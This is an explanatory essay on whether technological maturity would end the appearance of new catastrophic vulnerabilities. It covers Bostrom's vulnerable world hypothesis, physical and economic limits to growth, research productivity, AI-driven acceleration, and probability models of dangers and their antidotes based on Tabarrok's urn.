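# Technological maturity and whether new catastrophic vulnerabilities eventually stop appearing

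## What technological maturity and a vulnerable world mean

Technological maturity is the condition of a civilization that has come close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that it could ever feasibly achieve. Such a civilization would have little of importance left to invent. People disagree about whether it would also have stopped finding new ways to destroy itself, and whether it could protect itself against those it had already found. On the hopeful view, dangerous inventions are limited in number, as other inventions are, and once they have all been found, defenders face a fixed list of threats and have plenty of time to deal with them. On the opposing view, the list may include weapons that nobody can defend against, and a civilization that has invented them remains exposed to them for as long as it lasts.

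Most of the vocabulary for this dispute comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave the definition of maturity above and sketched what a mature civilization could presumably do: settle space with self-replicating probes, modify human biology, and build computers powerful enough to run superintelligent minds. The maximum in the definition is what a civilization could reach given unlimited time and no catastrophe. Progress might well stop before a civilization is mature. A stable global regime that blocked further research, for instance, could end invention while most of what is possible remained undiscovered, which Bostrom calls plateauing. A mature civilization could still have a few discoveries ahead of it, because the definition requires only capabilities close to the maximum.

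In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so a different technology may supply the same capability. A line of research may also go unfunded for a long time until general progress in instruments and understanding makes it so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom noted that the conjecture could be false if a technology consistent with physical law were too hard to develop, however long people tried, or if people never got round to developing one within their reach. The conjecture does not address whether the number of possible inventions is finite.

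If the conjecture is true, a civilization that lasts long enough will obtain every possible protective capability and every possible destructive one. The conjecture does not guarantee that a protective capability exists for each destructive one. Even where a defense is possible, a civilization may not survive long enough to develop it if the weapon comes much earlier.

### The urn of inventions and "easy nukes"

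In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Some peoples have fallen to inventions made elsewhere, as the indigenous populations of the Americas did to European seafaring and military power, but humanity as a whole has not yet drawn a black ball. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy. He also stresses that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Emptying the urn would therefore mean that no new technologies appear, but all those already invented would remain.

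Bostrom used the image more narrowly in the 2013 paper, where a black ball was something easy to make that does extremely widespread harm and "against which effective defense is infeasible". The 2019 definition doesn't require that defense be infeasible. Under it, a black ball can have an antidote, a technology that removes or greatly reduces its danger, as long as the antidote would by default come too late to help.

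The main illustration is a counterfactual history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce, and more than seventy years after Hiroshima only nine states had nuclear weapons. In the "easy nukes" scenario, anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

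In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can persuade other physicists to stay silent only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. The US government could close university physics departments, but the displaced researchers would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. Scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently. Confiscating glass and batteries would take years and would miss some of both, and hardly any civilization could give up metal. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Even a total collapse would not end the danger for good, because survivors would remember the method, or their descendants would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear physics.

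### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, Bostrom proposes that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

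That condition is a world order with three features, and today's world has all of them:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
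- Diverse motives. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50 percent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 percent or less. Bostrom chose this threshold because a disaster on that scale would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic preventive measures. He mentions a stricter version, about existential catastrophe, only in passing. The threshold is still far short of extinction, so a civilization could suffer devastation, perhaps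 more than once, and still recover and survive in the long run.

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability by the route that leads to disaster.

- Type-0 is an accident. A technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean well and coordinate properly devastate civilization by using it, as they would if a particle physics experiment set off a process that destroyed the planet.
- Type-1 is the "easy nukes" type. Destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about.
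- Type-2a involves powerful actors, usually states, that are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it. An example is a Cold War in which whichever side launched its missiles first would have escaped retaliation.
- Type-2b involves a great many actors who each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the damage adds up to devastation. Imagine global warming with a rise of 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

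In Type-1 cases, a more destructive technology can be harder to use and still make the world vulnerable. If a semi-skilled team of five needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilization would probably fall within a few years. Only one group would have to succeed, and both the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda have tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

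A vulnerability can open and later close. In "easy nukes" it opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It closes if technology advances until people can affordably stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage. It also closes if technology regresses until nobody can produce the explosions, although stockpiled bombs could remain a danger even after a deep regress. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom remarks that protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible. A vulnerability can also stay open without ending in catastrophe, if civilization moves far enough out of the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom calls such a world stabilized, and looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance to achieve it.

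The vulnerable world hypothesis bears on technological maturity through the possibility of permanent vulnerability. One measure in the 2019 paper is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defenses arrive first or soon after. Bostrom concedes that this measure alone offers no solution where "destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity", and he restates the definition of maturity in a note to that phrase. He allows for such cases but does not try to show that any exist.

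Bostrom also does not try to show that the hypothesis is true. He regards it as an open question, but says the available evidence would not justify any confidence that it is false. If it is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed, because the predicted devastation depends on the semi-anarchic default condition persisting. The words "at some point" also allow a fairly hopeful reading, in which the vulnerability appears partway through technological development and disappears before the end. The hypothesis would then be true, but a civilization that survived to maturity could still be safe.

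### Risks of staying and risks of moving

How much an end to invention would help depends on whether the danger comes from making discoveries or from living with them. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition and grows with the time spent there, like the risk of flooding for a family living on a flood plain. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from making a change, and people face it once, like the risk of having an operation. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives asteroid impacts as an example of a state risk and the arrival of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

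Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build the distinction into economic models. In their simplest model, state risk depends on a civilization's level of technology, and transition risk increases with the rate at which it develops more. When development stops, transition risk falls to zero, but state risk stays at the level set by existing technologies. The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* therefore begins by noting that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, although many earlier models treat it as such.

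Type-0 vulnerabilities are mostly transition risks. The experiment either destroys the world the first time someone runs it or turns out to be harmless. "Easy nukes" is a state risk, present in every year that people know the method and can get glass, metal and a battery. An end to invention would prevent new kinds of fatal experiments, but it would not reduce the number of people able to build the bomb.

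### Three separate claims

The hope that technological maturity brings safety rests on three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that after some date, nobody discovers a new way to devastate civilization. The second is that defenses catch up with the dangers already known. The third is that the remaining risk falls low enough for civilization to survive for many thousands of years, not just the next few decades.

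If the bomb made of glass and metal were the last important discovery anyone ever made, dangerous discoveries would have stopped, but the risk would still be far too high for civilization to last. The method would still be common knowledge, and there may be no possible defense against a nuclear explosion in the middle of a city. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat of punishment would deter. In a population of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people, each able to destroy a city this year or next.

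Defenses that work fairly well might not be enough either. If each of those eight thousand people tried once, and detectors and guards stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, about eighty cities would still be lost. Most people would say that a defense with a 99 percent success rate had caught up with the threat, and they would be right if each weapon destroyed only one building. A civilization could in principle survive "easy nukes" with no technical defense, by policing its population so closely that nobody ever finished a bomb. The vulnerability would still exist, though, and survival would depend on the policing never failing.

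## Whether invention can run out

Dangerous discoveries could stop because people gave up looking for anything new, or because nothing new was left to find. People can resume abandoned research, so the hope of lasting safety depends on possible inventions eventually running out.

Bostrom compares technological progress to pouring sand into a box of large but finite volume. The sand is research effort, and the box represents all the basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide. Where people pour the sand determines where it piles up first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Bostrom assumes the finite volume and does not argue for it separately. He does argue that technology is unlikely to level off permanently at a point not far above today's. A long series of difficult but feasible steps would only delay progress. A real barrier would have to consist of enormously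 complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts, and it would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence alike. This argument makes an early plateau implausible, but it gives weaker support to the full completion conjecture, which covers every important capability, including the hardest.

The conjecture also sets no date for completion, which could take two hundred years or a million, and it does not apply if research effectively stops. Bostrom thinks a permanent stop would be hard to achieve because the ban would have to cover every country and underground movement and hold for tens of thousands of years.

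### Physical limits

There are good physical reasons to think that the performance of technology has a ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. All the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, could therefore power at most about 6 × 10³⁷ erasures per second. Engineers could partly avoid this limit with colder computers, or with reversible ones that erase very little.

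Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated in 2000 how fast any computer of a given mass could run. In quantum mechanics, a system's energy limits how quickly it can change from one distinct state to another. A one-kilogram computer that converted all its mass into energy for computing could perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ elementary operations per second. Its interior would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, so the practical limit is presumably much lower. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about 10³⁵ times slower than the theoretical limit. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would reach that limit in about 230 years.

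Growth in energy use on Earth meets a limit on a similar timescale. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet can lose only by radiating it into space, and it must get hotter to radiate more. According to Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, if energy use grew by about 2 percent a year, the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. The underlying calculation uses 2.3 percent, which multiplies consumption by ten every century. Moving industry into space would help for a while, but within 2,500 years consumption would equal the output of all the stars in the Milky Way.

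### Karnofsky's calculation

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to the whole economy and to matter. He assumes growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. An economy growing at this rate doubles about every 35 years, since 1.02³⁵ is almost exactly 2.

| Years from now | Doublings | Size of the economy (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 2 |
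| 350 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | about 29 | about 400 million |
| 5,000 | about 143 | about 10⁴³ |
| 8,200 | about 234 | about 3 × 10⁷⁰ |

The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in 8,200 years. If the economy grew at its present rate for that long, each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at this rate will end within 10,000 years, through stagnation, collapse, or a burst of much faster growth that reaches the limits early. If the economy doubled every year, growth could continue for at most about 250 years.

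Slower growth mostly postpones the problem. At 0.2 percent a year, the economy would reach the same size after about 81,000 years. A reader who had co-written a paper on the subject argued, in reply to the EA Forum copy of *This Can't Go On*, that fundamental physics limits growth beyond 10,000 years even at rates far below 2 percent.

Some readers objected that an economy can create more value without using more matter, by writing better songs, for example. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is conceivable and tries to show how much it would require. Suppose the best second of somebody's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person who spent a whole year in that state. Annual growth of 2 percent would reach this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, but his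 figure for the seconds in a year is ten times too high.) Some 1,200 years later, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still. Karnofsky says he never meant this as a mathematical proof, but it is hard to see why anyone would expect a trend a couple of centuries old to continue that far.

The calculation applies to growth by a constant percentage, but invention could continue for a very long time after such growth ends. If the economy added the same absolute amount every year, equal to 2 percent of its present size, it would be only 165 times as large as today after 8,200 years, and the number of atoms would not limit it. Growth would have slowed to about a hundredth of a percent a year, but people would have kept inventing things throughout.

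### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If invention were close to running out, one might expect researchers to achieve less and less for the same effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found something like this nearly everywhere they looked in the US economy. They define research productivity as the rate of economic growth divided by the effective number of researchers. For the economy as a whole, they measure growth by total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. They estimate the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

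Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort in the United States rose by a factor of 23 while growth stayed level or fell somewhat. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Bloom and colleagues (2020) also examined particular technologies, in case the total was misleading. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For crop yields and for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease, research productivity fell by around 5 percent a year, although in two areas of cancer research it rose for about a decade after 1975 before it fell. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, which reviews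 this work alongside other evidence, reaches much the same conclusion.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the normal case. After 25 doublings of chip density, the next doubling adds more than 30 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each of them adds well over a million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

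*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges Bloom and colleagues more directly. It separates two steps that they combine, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth, and uses patents to measure ideas. The data cover private US firms that had employees between 1977 and 2021. Patents per dollar of research spending rose over the four decades to 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research obtained about 2.6 percent more patents, and by the mid-2010s about 4.8 percent more. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. Growth fell for other reasons, and Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

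Patents are an imperfect measure, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because many ideas, possibly including the most important ones, never become patents. An invention must be new, useful and not obvious to qualify for a patent, but it doesn't have to raise productivity by any particular percentage. The two findings can both be true if firms are producing many new devices and methods, each of which improves on a higher base and so adds a smaller percentage.

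Neither finding reveals how much remains to be discovered. One type of growth model that fits the evidence of Bloom and colleagues has the equation

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. Their estimate of β for the whole economy is 3.4. Suppose that technology is now improving by 1.5 percent a year and that the number of researchers never grows again. The equation then implies that A takes about 190 years to double. The next doubling takes nearly 2,000 years and the one after that about 21,000. Progress becomes imperceptible within any human lifetime, but it has no ceiling, and given enough time A exceeds any level one cares to name. A different model, with a fixed ceiling a long way above us, could match the same eighty years of data equally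 well.

### Endless designs from a finite set of parts

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, provided they have the right knowledge. He also argues that there is no final stock of knowledge, because every solution leads to new and better problems, and people will always be near the beginning however much they learn. The first claim is close to Bostrom's completion conjecture, but Deutsch and Bostrom disagree about whether the list of possible inventions ever ends.

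In Paul Romer's 1990 model of economic growth, as Fort and colleagues describe it, the number of potential ideas is infinite and each discovery makes later ones easier. Romer saw no sign at the time that research opportunities were diminishing.

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman proposed that combining old ideas could maintain the supply of new ones. Start with four ideas, which form six pairs. If every pair yields a new idea, there are now ten. Ten ideas form 45 pairs, of which people have already tried six, so the next round adds 39 and brings the total to 49. One more round brings it to 1,180. Most combinations are useless, so Weitzman lets only some succeed, but the number of possible combinations still soon grows far faster than any economy can. In his model, growth is eventually limited by the effort needed to turn promising combinations into something usable.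 People would find ideas becoming harder to develop even as the supply of untried ones kept increasing.

New designs can keep appearing without new basic parts. Living things build proteins mainly from 20 kinds of amino acid, and there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains of 100 amino acids. The visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no civilization could ever make one of each. Bostrom says in a note that any finite part of the universe may permit only finitely many configurations. If so, the number of possible designs is also finite, but no civilization could try them all.

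Deutsch's and Weitzman's views are therefore largely compatible with Bostrom's, because the completion conjecture is about basic capabilities. Flight is a capability, and airliners, gliders and helicopters are designs that provide it. A civilization might acquire every basic capability and still produce new designs, music and mathematics for as long as it lasted.

However, the line between a capability and a design is awkward when the question is danger. People acquired the ability to set off nuclear explosions in 1945. "Easy nukes" would only have made this cheaper and simpler, but millions of people, rather than nine states, would then have been able to destroy a city. If "basic capability" means the power to cause a nuclear explosion, a civilization could complete the list of capabilities with black balls still in the urn, including attacks assembled entirely from known technologies. If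 the term also covers how cheaply and easily people can do something, completing the list would rule out such surprises, but the list would be vastly longer and the claim that anyone will complete it much less plausible.

### Whether anyone could know that the urn was empty

A civilization could tell that some of its technologies had little room left to improve. For example, if its computers released only slightly more heat per erased bit than Landauer's minimum, its engineers would know that no invention could reduce that heat much further. They could know this only because there is a physical limit and they can measure how far they are from it. No known law sets a comparable limit on how easy it could become to kill a billion people.

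Engineers and scientists can also use simulations and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can build yet. Bostrom, following the engineer Eric Drexler, calls this theoretical applied science. He considers it the best available method for judging what is feasible, though it will not always give a definite answer. It is better at confirming that a proposed device would work than at showing that nobody will ever think of a more dangerous one. Bostrom also observes that people conceived of many of the gravest known risks only in recent decades, and infers that others probably remain to be found.

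A long period without dangerous discoveries would be limited evidence that none remain. If such discoveries occur at random at a steady average rate, a thousand years without one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about three per thousand years. The inference also requires that people kept searching throughout. A society that had banned research, or lost interest in it, would also go a thousand years without a dangerous discovery, even if many remained to be found.

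### How AI changes the timing

At the present pace, technological maturity could easily be thousands of years away, if it is attainable at all. AI that does the work of researchers might bring it much closer. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that such AI would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would begin soon after the combined research effort of AI systems matched that of all human researchers.

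Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, on the trends of early 2025, would grow at least 25-fold a year, because developers are making models more efficient and buying more chips to run them. They use the same kind of equation as Bloom and colleagues, with a further allowance for duplicated work, and calculate that achieving a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise about 600-fold in that time. In their conservative scenario, where power shortages have already halted the growth of training runs, effort still rises ten-million-fold, enough for more than 300 years of progress at the old rate.

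Their forecast is based partly on a finding by the evaluation organization METR that the length of the tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. METR has since found faster doubling among more recent models.

The main objection is that research takes more than thought. Laboratories need equipment, and a drug trial takes as long as the drug takes to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI systems could design far better experiments and replace some with simulations, and that rapid progress in fields like mathematics and computer science could raise the average even if medicine made no progress. They acknowledge in a note that the answer depends on the model. Philip Trammell, who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, pointed out to them that extra researchers might become almost useless once the only work left was experiments that have to be done in sequence. In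 a version of the model based on that idea, the ten-million-fold increase makes progress only a little more than ten times faster, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. With that allowance, MacAskill and Moorhouse write, "the case no longer seems clear". They still consider a century's worth of progress in a decade more likely than not.

AI researchers were more cautious in the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of human-level machine intelligence, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. These medians had not changed since 2016, but they predate most of the recent progress in AI.

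The average rate of progress across fields is also a poor guide to when a civilization will reach maturity. Fast progress in mathematics can offset slow progress in medicine in a century's total advances, but a civilization is not mature until the slow fields have caught up. If those fields include vaccines and other defenses that need long trials, an acceleration could speed up the arrival of weapons more than the arrival of defenses.

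People and institutions would not speed up to match either. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban Missile Crisis is over in 31 hours.

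## The argument that danger ends when invention does

A finite supply of inventions would not by itself make civilization safe. The optimistic argument needs several further steps, and it is easier to assess with its premises set out separately:

1. Only a finite number of possible technologies could devastate civilization.
2. A civilization that survives and keeps searching will eventually discover all of them.
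3. After that, nothing new will take defenders by surprise.
4. Defenders will then have unlimited time to prepare.
5. Every dangerous technology has an antidote that people can afford.

Premises 1 and 2 support the claim that dangerous discoveries stop. Premise 1 is almost enough, because if the list of dangerous discoveries is finite, somebody must eventually make the last one. It doesn't require all invention to end, since harmless inventions could continue. Premise 2 rules out dangers that stay hidden for a very long time and then turn up.

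Premises 3, 4 and 5 support the claim that defenses catch up. Premise 3 follows from the first two only if the list includes new combinations and cheaper versions of known weapons. But defenders might not have to wait for the end of the list. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies, or "tech tree", that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

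Premise 4 holds only for a civilization that survives in the meantime. A civilization that had just discovered "easy nukes" would have weeks or months to prepare, even if its future could otherwise be very long. The five premises also don't establish that the remaining risk falls low enough for lasting survival. That would require a sixth premise, that the antidotes stop almost every attack.

### An online debate in 2009

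Some of these premises came up in a 2009 online debate, which began with an essay whose author argued that continued discovery would probably end in destruction. The author started from a story about the Manhattan Project, in which some of the scientists put the chance that the first nuclear test would set fire to the atmosphere at three in a million. They went ahead because losing the war seemed a much greater danger. If somebody took a gamble of that size once a century, civilization would last about 33 million years on average. But if such gambles became twice as frequent every century, it would last only about 2,000 years. The author thought that as long as technology kept changing, weapons would often arrive before the defenses against them.

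The author considered whether technology might settle into a safe state and rejected the idea, because defenses would have to keep the risk below one in a million per century and the author knew of no defensive technology that failed so rarely. One reader spotted a mistake in this argument, which is that how reliable a defense has to be depends on how often it is tested. If the danger is three in a million per century to begin with, a defense that fails one time in three reduces it to one in a million.

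Another reader suggested that the laws of nature might allow only a finite number of apocalyptic technologies. A third reasoned that, unless the chance of such a limit was practically zero, destruction could be inevitable only if some weapons remained threatening after both attack and defense had fully matured. The author replied that whether a limit exists is a single fact about the universe, so the claim that one exists has to be false only once. The third reader answered that, if so, the essay had shown only that civilization might be doomed, as far as anyone knew.

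The reader was right about this, but the optimists had not shown that civilization would be safe either, because a single weapon that still worked at technological maturity would be a permanent vulnerability.

### Tabarrok's urn

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) gives a much more developed version of the optimistic view. The essay allows that the vulnerable world hypothesis may be true and argues that rapid, unrestricted progress could still be the safest course. It keeps Bostrom's urn, from which people draw technologies at random without knowing what they will do, but lets one ball change the color of another. If people drew the means of stopping nuclear explosions before "easy nukes", then "easy nukes" would no longer be a black ball when they drew it.

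The argument rests on the assumption that technological progress will eventually level off, and that the resulting state of maturity is desirable and stable even if the path to it is dangerous. On this view, people would be safe if they discovered every possible technology at once. Some sequences of discovery are fatal, but no technology is incompatible with civilization in all circumstances.

Tabarrok then supposes that every black ball can be matched with a white ball that is its antidote, with no white ball used twice. He thinks such a matching almost certainly exists, because technology is so powerful and versatile and because he estimates there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones.

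The simplest case is an urn with one black ball and one white ball, where the white is the antidote to the black. If people draw neither, civilization stagnates until a natural disaster destroys it. If they draw both, one after the other, they have an even chance of drawing the antidote first and surviving to maturity. If each century of survival is worth one point, drawing both has an expected value of half a point for each century the mature civilization would last. This exceeds the value of stagnation only if the mature civilization would last more than twice as long as the stagnant one. Tabarrok's assumption that maturity is stable already implies that it would.

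### Five dangers and five antidotes

With more pairs, the odds get much worse. Suppose the urn contains n dangers, each with its own antidote, and the balls come out one at a time in random order. Each antidote has an even chance of preceding its danger, and the pairs are independent of one another, so the chance that every antidote comes first is

(1/2)ⁿ

For five pairs this is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, and for twenty it is about one in a million. Every danger in this urn has a perfect antidote, so a civilization that emptied the urn would be safe, but hardly any civilization would survive long enough to do so.

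Tabarrok proposes two remedies, which he calls wide and fast progress. Wide progress means having more people draw at once. If a danger and its antidote come out in the same handful, he counts the civilization as safe, so larger handfuls can only improve the odds. With five such pairs, or ten balls, the chances of safety are as follows.

| Balls drawn at a time | Chance that no danger precedes its antidote |
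|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 10 | 100% |

Drawing inventions in larger handfuls reduces the chance of disaster only modestly until the handfuls become enormous. Drawing half of all the important inventions in history at once would still leave an 80% chance of disaster.

Fast progress helps if a civilization can survive for a while after drawing a black ball. Bostrom wants defenses to arrive before a dangerous technology, or soon after it, for a similar reason. If the gap is short, other countermeasures or luck may keep civilization alive until the defenses arrive.

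To see how much a survivable interval matters, suppose that the ten inventions arrive at random times over 1,000 years, and that civilization can withstand each danger for a fixed number of years before it needs the antidote. If w is that interval as a fraction of the whole period, the chance of surviving one pair is

1 − (1 − w)²/2

and the chance of surviving all five is this number to the fifth power.

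| Survivable interval | Chance for one pair | Chance for all five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 100 years | 59.5% | 7.5% |
| 200 years | 68% | 14.5% |
| 500 years | 87.5% | 51% |

Five centuries is a long time to live with an unsolved threat of this kind, but w is a fraction of the whole period of invention, so a civilization can also increase it by inventing faster. With a survivable interval of 50 years, the chance of getting through all five pairs is about 5 percent if the inventions are spread over 1,000 years, and 51 percent if they are spread over 100. If they all arrive within 50 years, survival is certain. Tabarrok argues for speed on these grounds, because acceleration brings later inventions forward by more years than earlier ones and so shortens the gap between a danger and its antidote. His example is terraforming, which might let a small group wreck a planet's atmosphere.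 If it usually precedes the technology for settling other planets, faster progress shortens the period in which everyone lives on the one planet at risk.

A fixed interval is a simplification, since an open danger might cause disaster in its first year or its hundredth. Suppose instead that each danger has a 1 percent chance of destroying civilization every year until its antidote arrives. The chance of surviving all five is then about 7 percent over 1,000 years and 49 percent over 100, so speed helps here too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a loosely similar formal result about faster growth.

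All these figures treat an antidote as effective from the day somebody discovers it. But a vaccine protects nobody until a factory makes it and people take it, and a settlement on Mars is no refuge until it can support itself. Suppose an antidote takes 30 years to deploy, and civilization can survive an open danger for only 10 years. The antidote then has to be discovered at least 20 years before the danger. If the inventions are spread over 1,000 years, the chance that all five antidotes come early enough is about 2.6 percent. If the same inventions arrive within 100 years, the chance falls to 0.3 percent, and if they arrive within 20 years it is zero. Under these assumptions, discovering everything at once, which is Tabarrok's picture of safety, would destroy civilization.

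Whether faster progress helps therefore depends on whether a civilization can survive a danger long enough to deploy the antidote. It could also shorten deployment, for example by making factories quicker to build, but clinical trials and institutions may not keep pace with discovery.

### Choosing the order

The calculations also assume that people draw blindly. Bostrom proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. This requires some foresight, so he imagines balls with textures that hint at their color. In the version with no survivable interval, raising each antidote's chance of coming first from 50 to 90 percent would raise the chance of surviving all five pairs from 3 to 59 percent, an improvement that few of the other changes considered here would match.

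Tabarrok doubts that governments could restrict dangerous research well. A rule against such research also delays antidotes in the same field, and the people most likely to obey it may be the least dangerous. If governments banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers, companies that make fuel for power stations would comply, while North Korea might not. He prefers to leave the choice to individual researchers and funders, and to speed up good technologies instead of banning bad ones. Regulators would probably make many mistakes, as he expects, but they would not need to be very accurate to do better than choosing at random, provided their mistakes did not mainly delay antidotes.

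Bostrom also imagines elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags others along. Tabarrok gives the example of research on cheaper vaccine production, which may also make pathogens easier to produce. Such links could shorten the time between a danger and its antidote, which helps if the interval is survivable. They could also force the danger to come first, if nobody can design the antidote until they have studied the danger.

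### What the model takes for granted

Tabarrok argues that if maturity is stable, every dangerous technology must eventually be disarmed by another. The inference is valid, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks some weapons have no countermeasure, because they will doubt for the same reason that maturity is stable. When a reader pressed him, Tabarrok said he doubted that any technology was incompatible with civilization in all contexts, but conceded that he couldn't prove it.

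The best reply on Tabarrok's behalf relies on Bostrom's broad definition of technology, which includes institutions, organizational methods and ideas. A civilization that had discovered everything would know the best possible ways to keep the peace and to stop people from using weapons, as well as the best vaccines and shelters. It might be safe even from a weapon with no technical defense, which makes stability much more plausible. But it would be safe because it had adopted Bostrom's own remedy of leaving the semi-anarchic default condition, and Tabarrok regards the powerful global state that Bostrom describes as a danger in itself.

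The ratio of one black ball to 500 million white ones also gives the argument little support. It would mean that dangerous technologies are rare, but not that any of the others can defeat them. If one harmless invention in a million worked against a particular danger, 500 million of them would include about 500 defenses, but if physics ruled out any defense, no number of inventions would provide one.

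Tabarrok's examples are more persuasive than the ratio because they show how different the antidotes to one danger can be. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment and genetic improvements to the immune system could each reduce the harm from an engineered pandemic. Against "easy nukes" he suggests explosion-resistant buildings, or vehicles powered by the same nuclear devices, which would let people live far apart. The biological examples are much easier to believe than the nuclear ones. Almost any invention that makes people richer would also help them pay for safety.

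The odds in the pairing calculation improve if each danger has several possible antidotes. With nine antidotes for each of the five dangers, any one of which is enough, the chance that at least one arrives in time is 90 percent for each danger and 59 percent for all five. One antidote can also protect against several dangers, so requiring that no antidote be used twice is stricter than the argument needs. A single invention that worked against all five would have one chance in six of coming before all of them, which is low but about five times the chance that five separate antidotes would all arrive in time.

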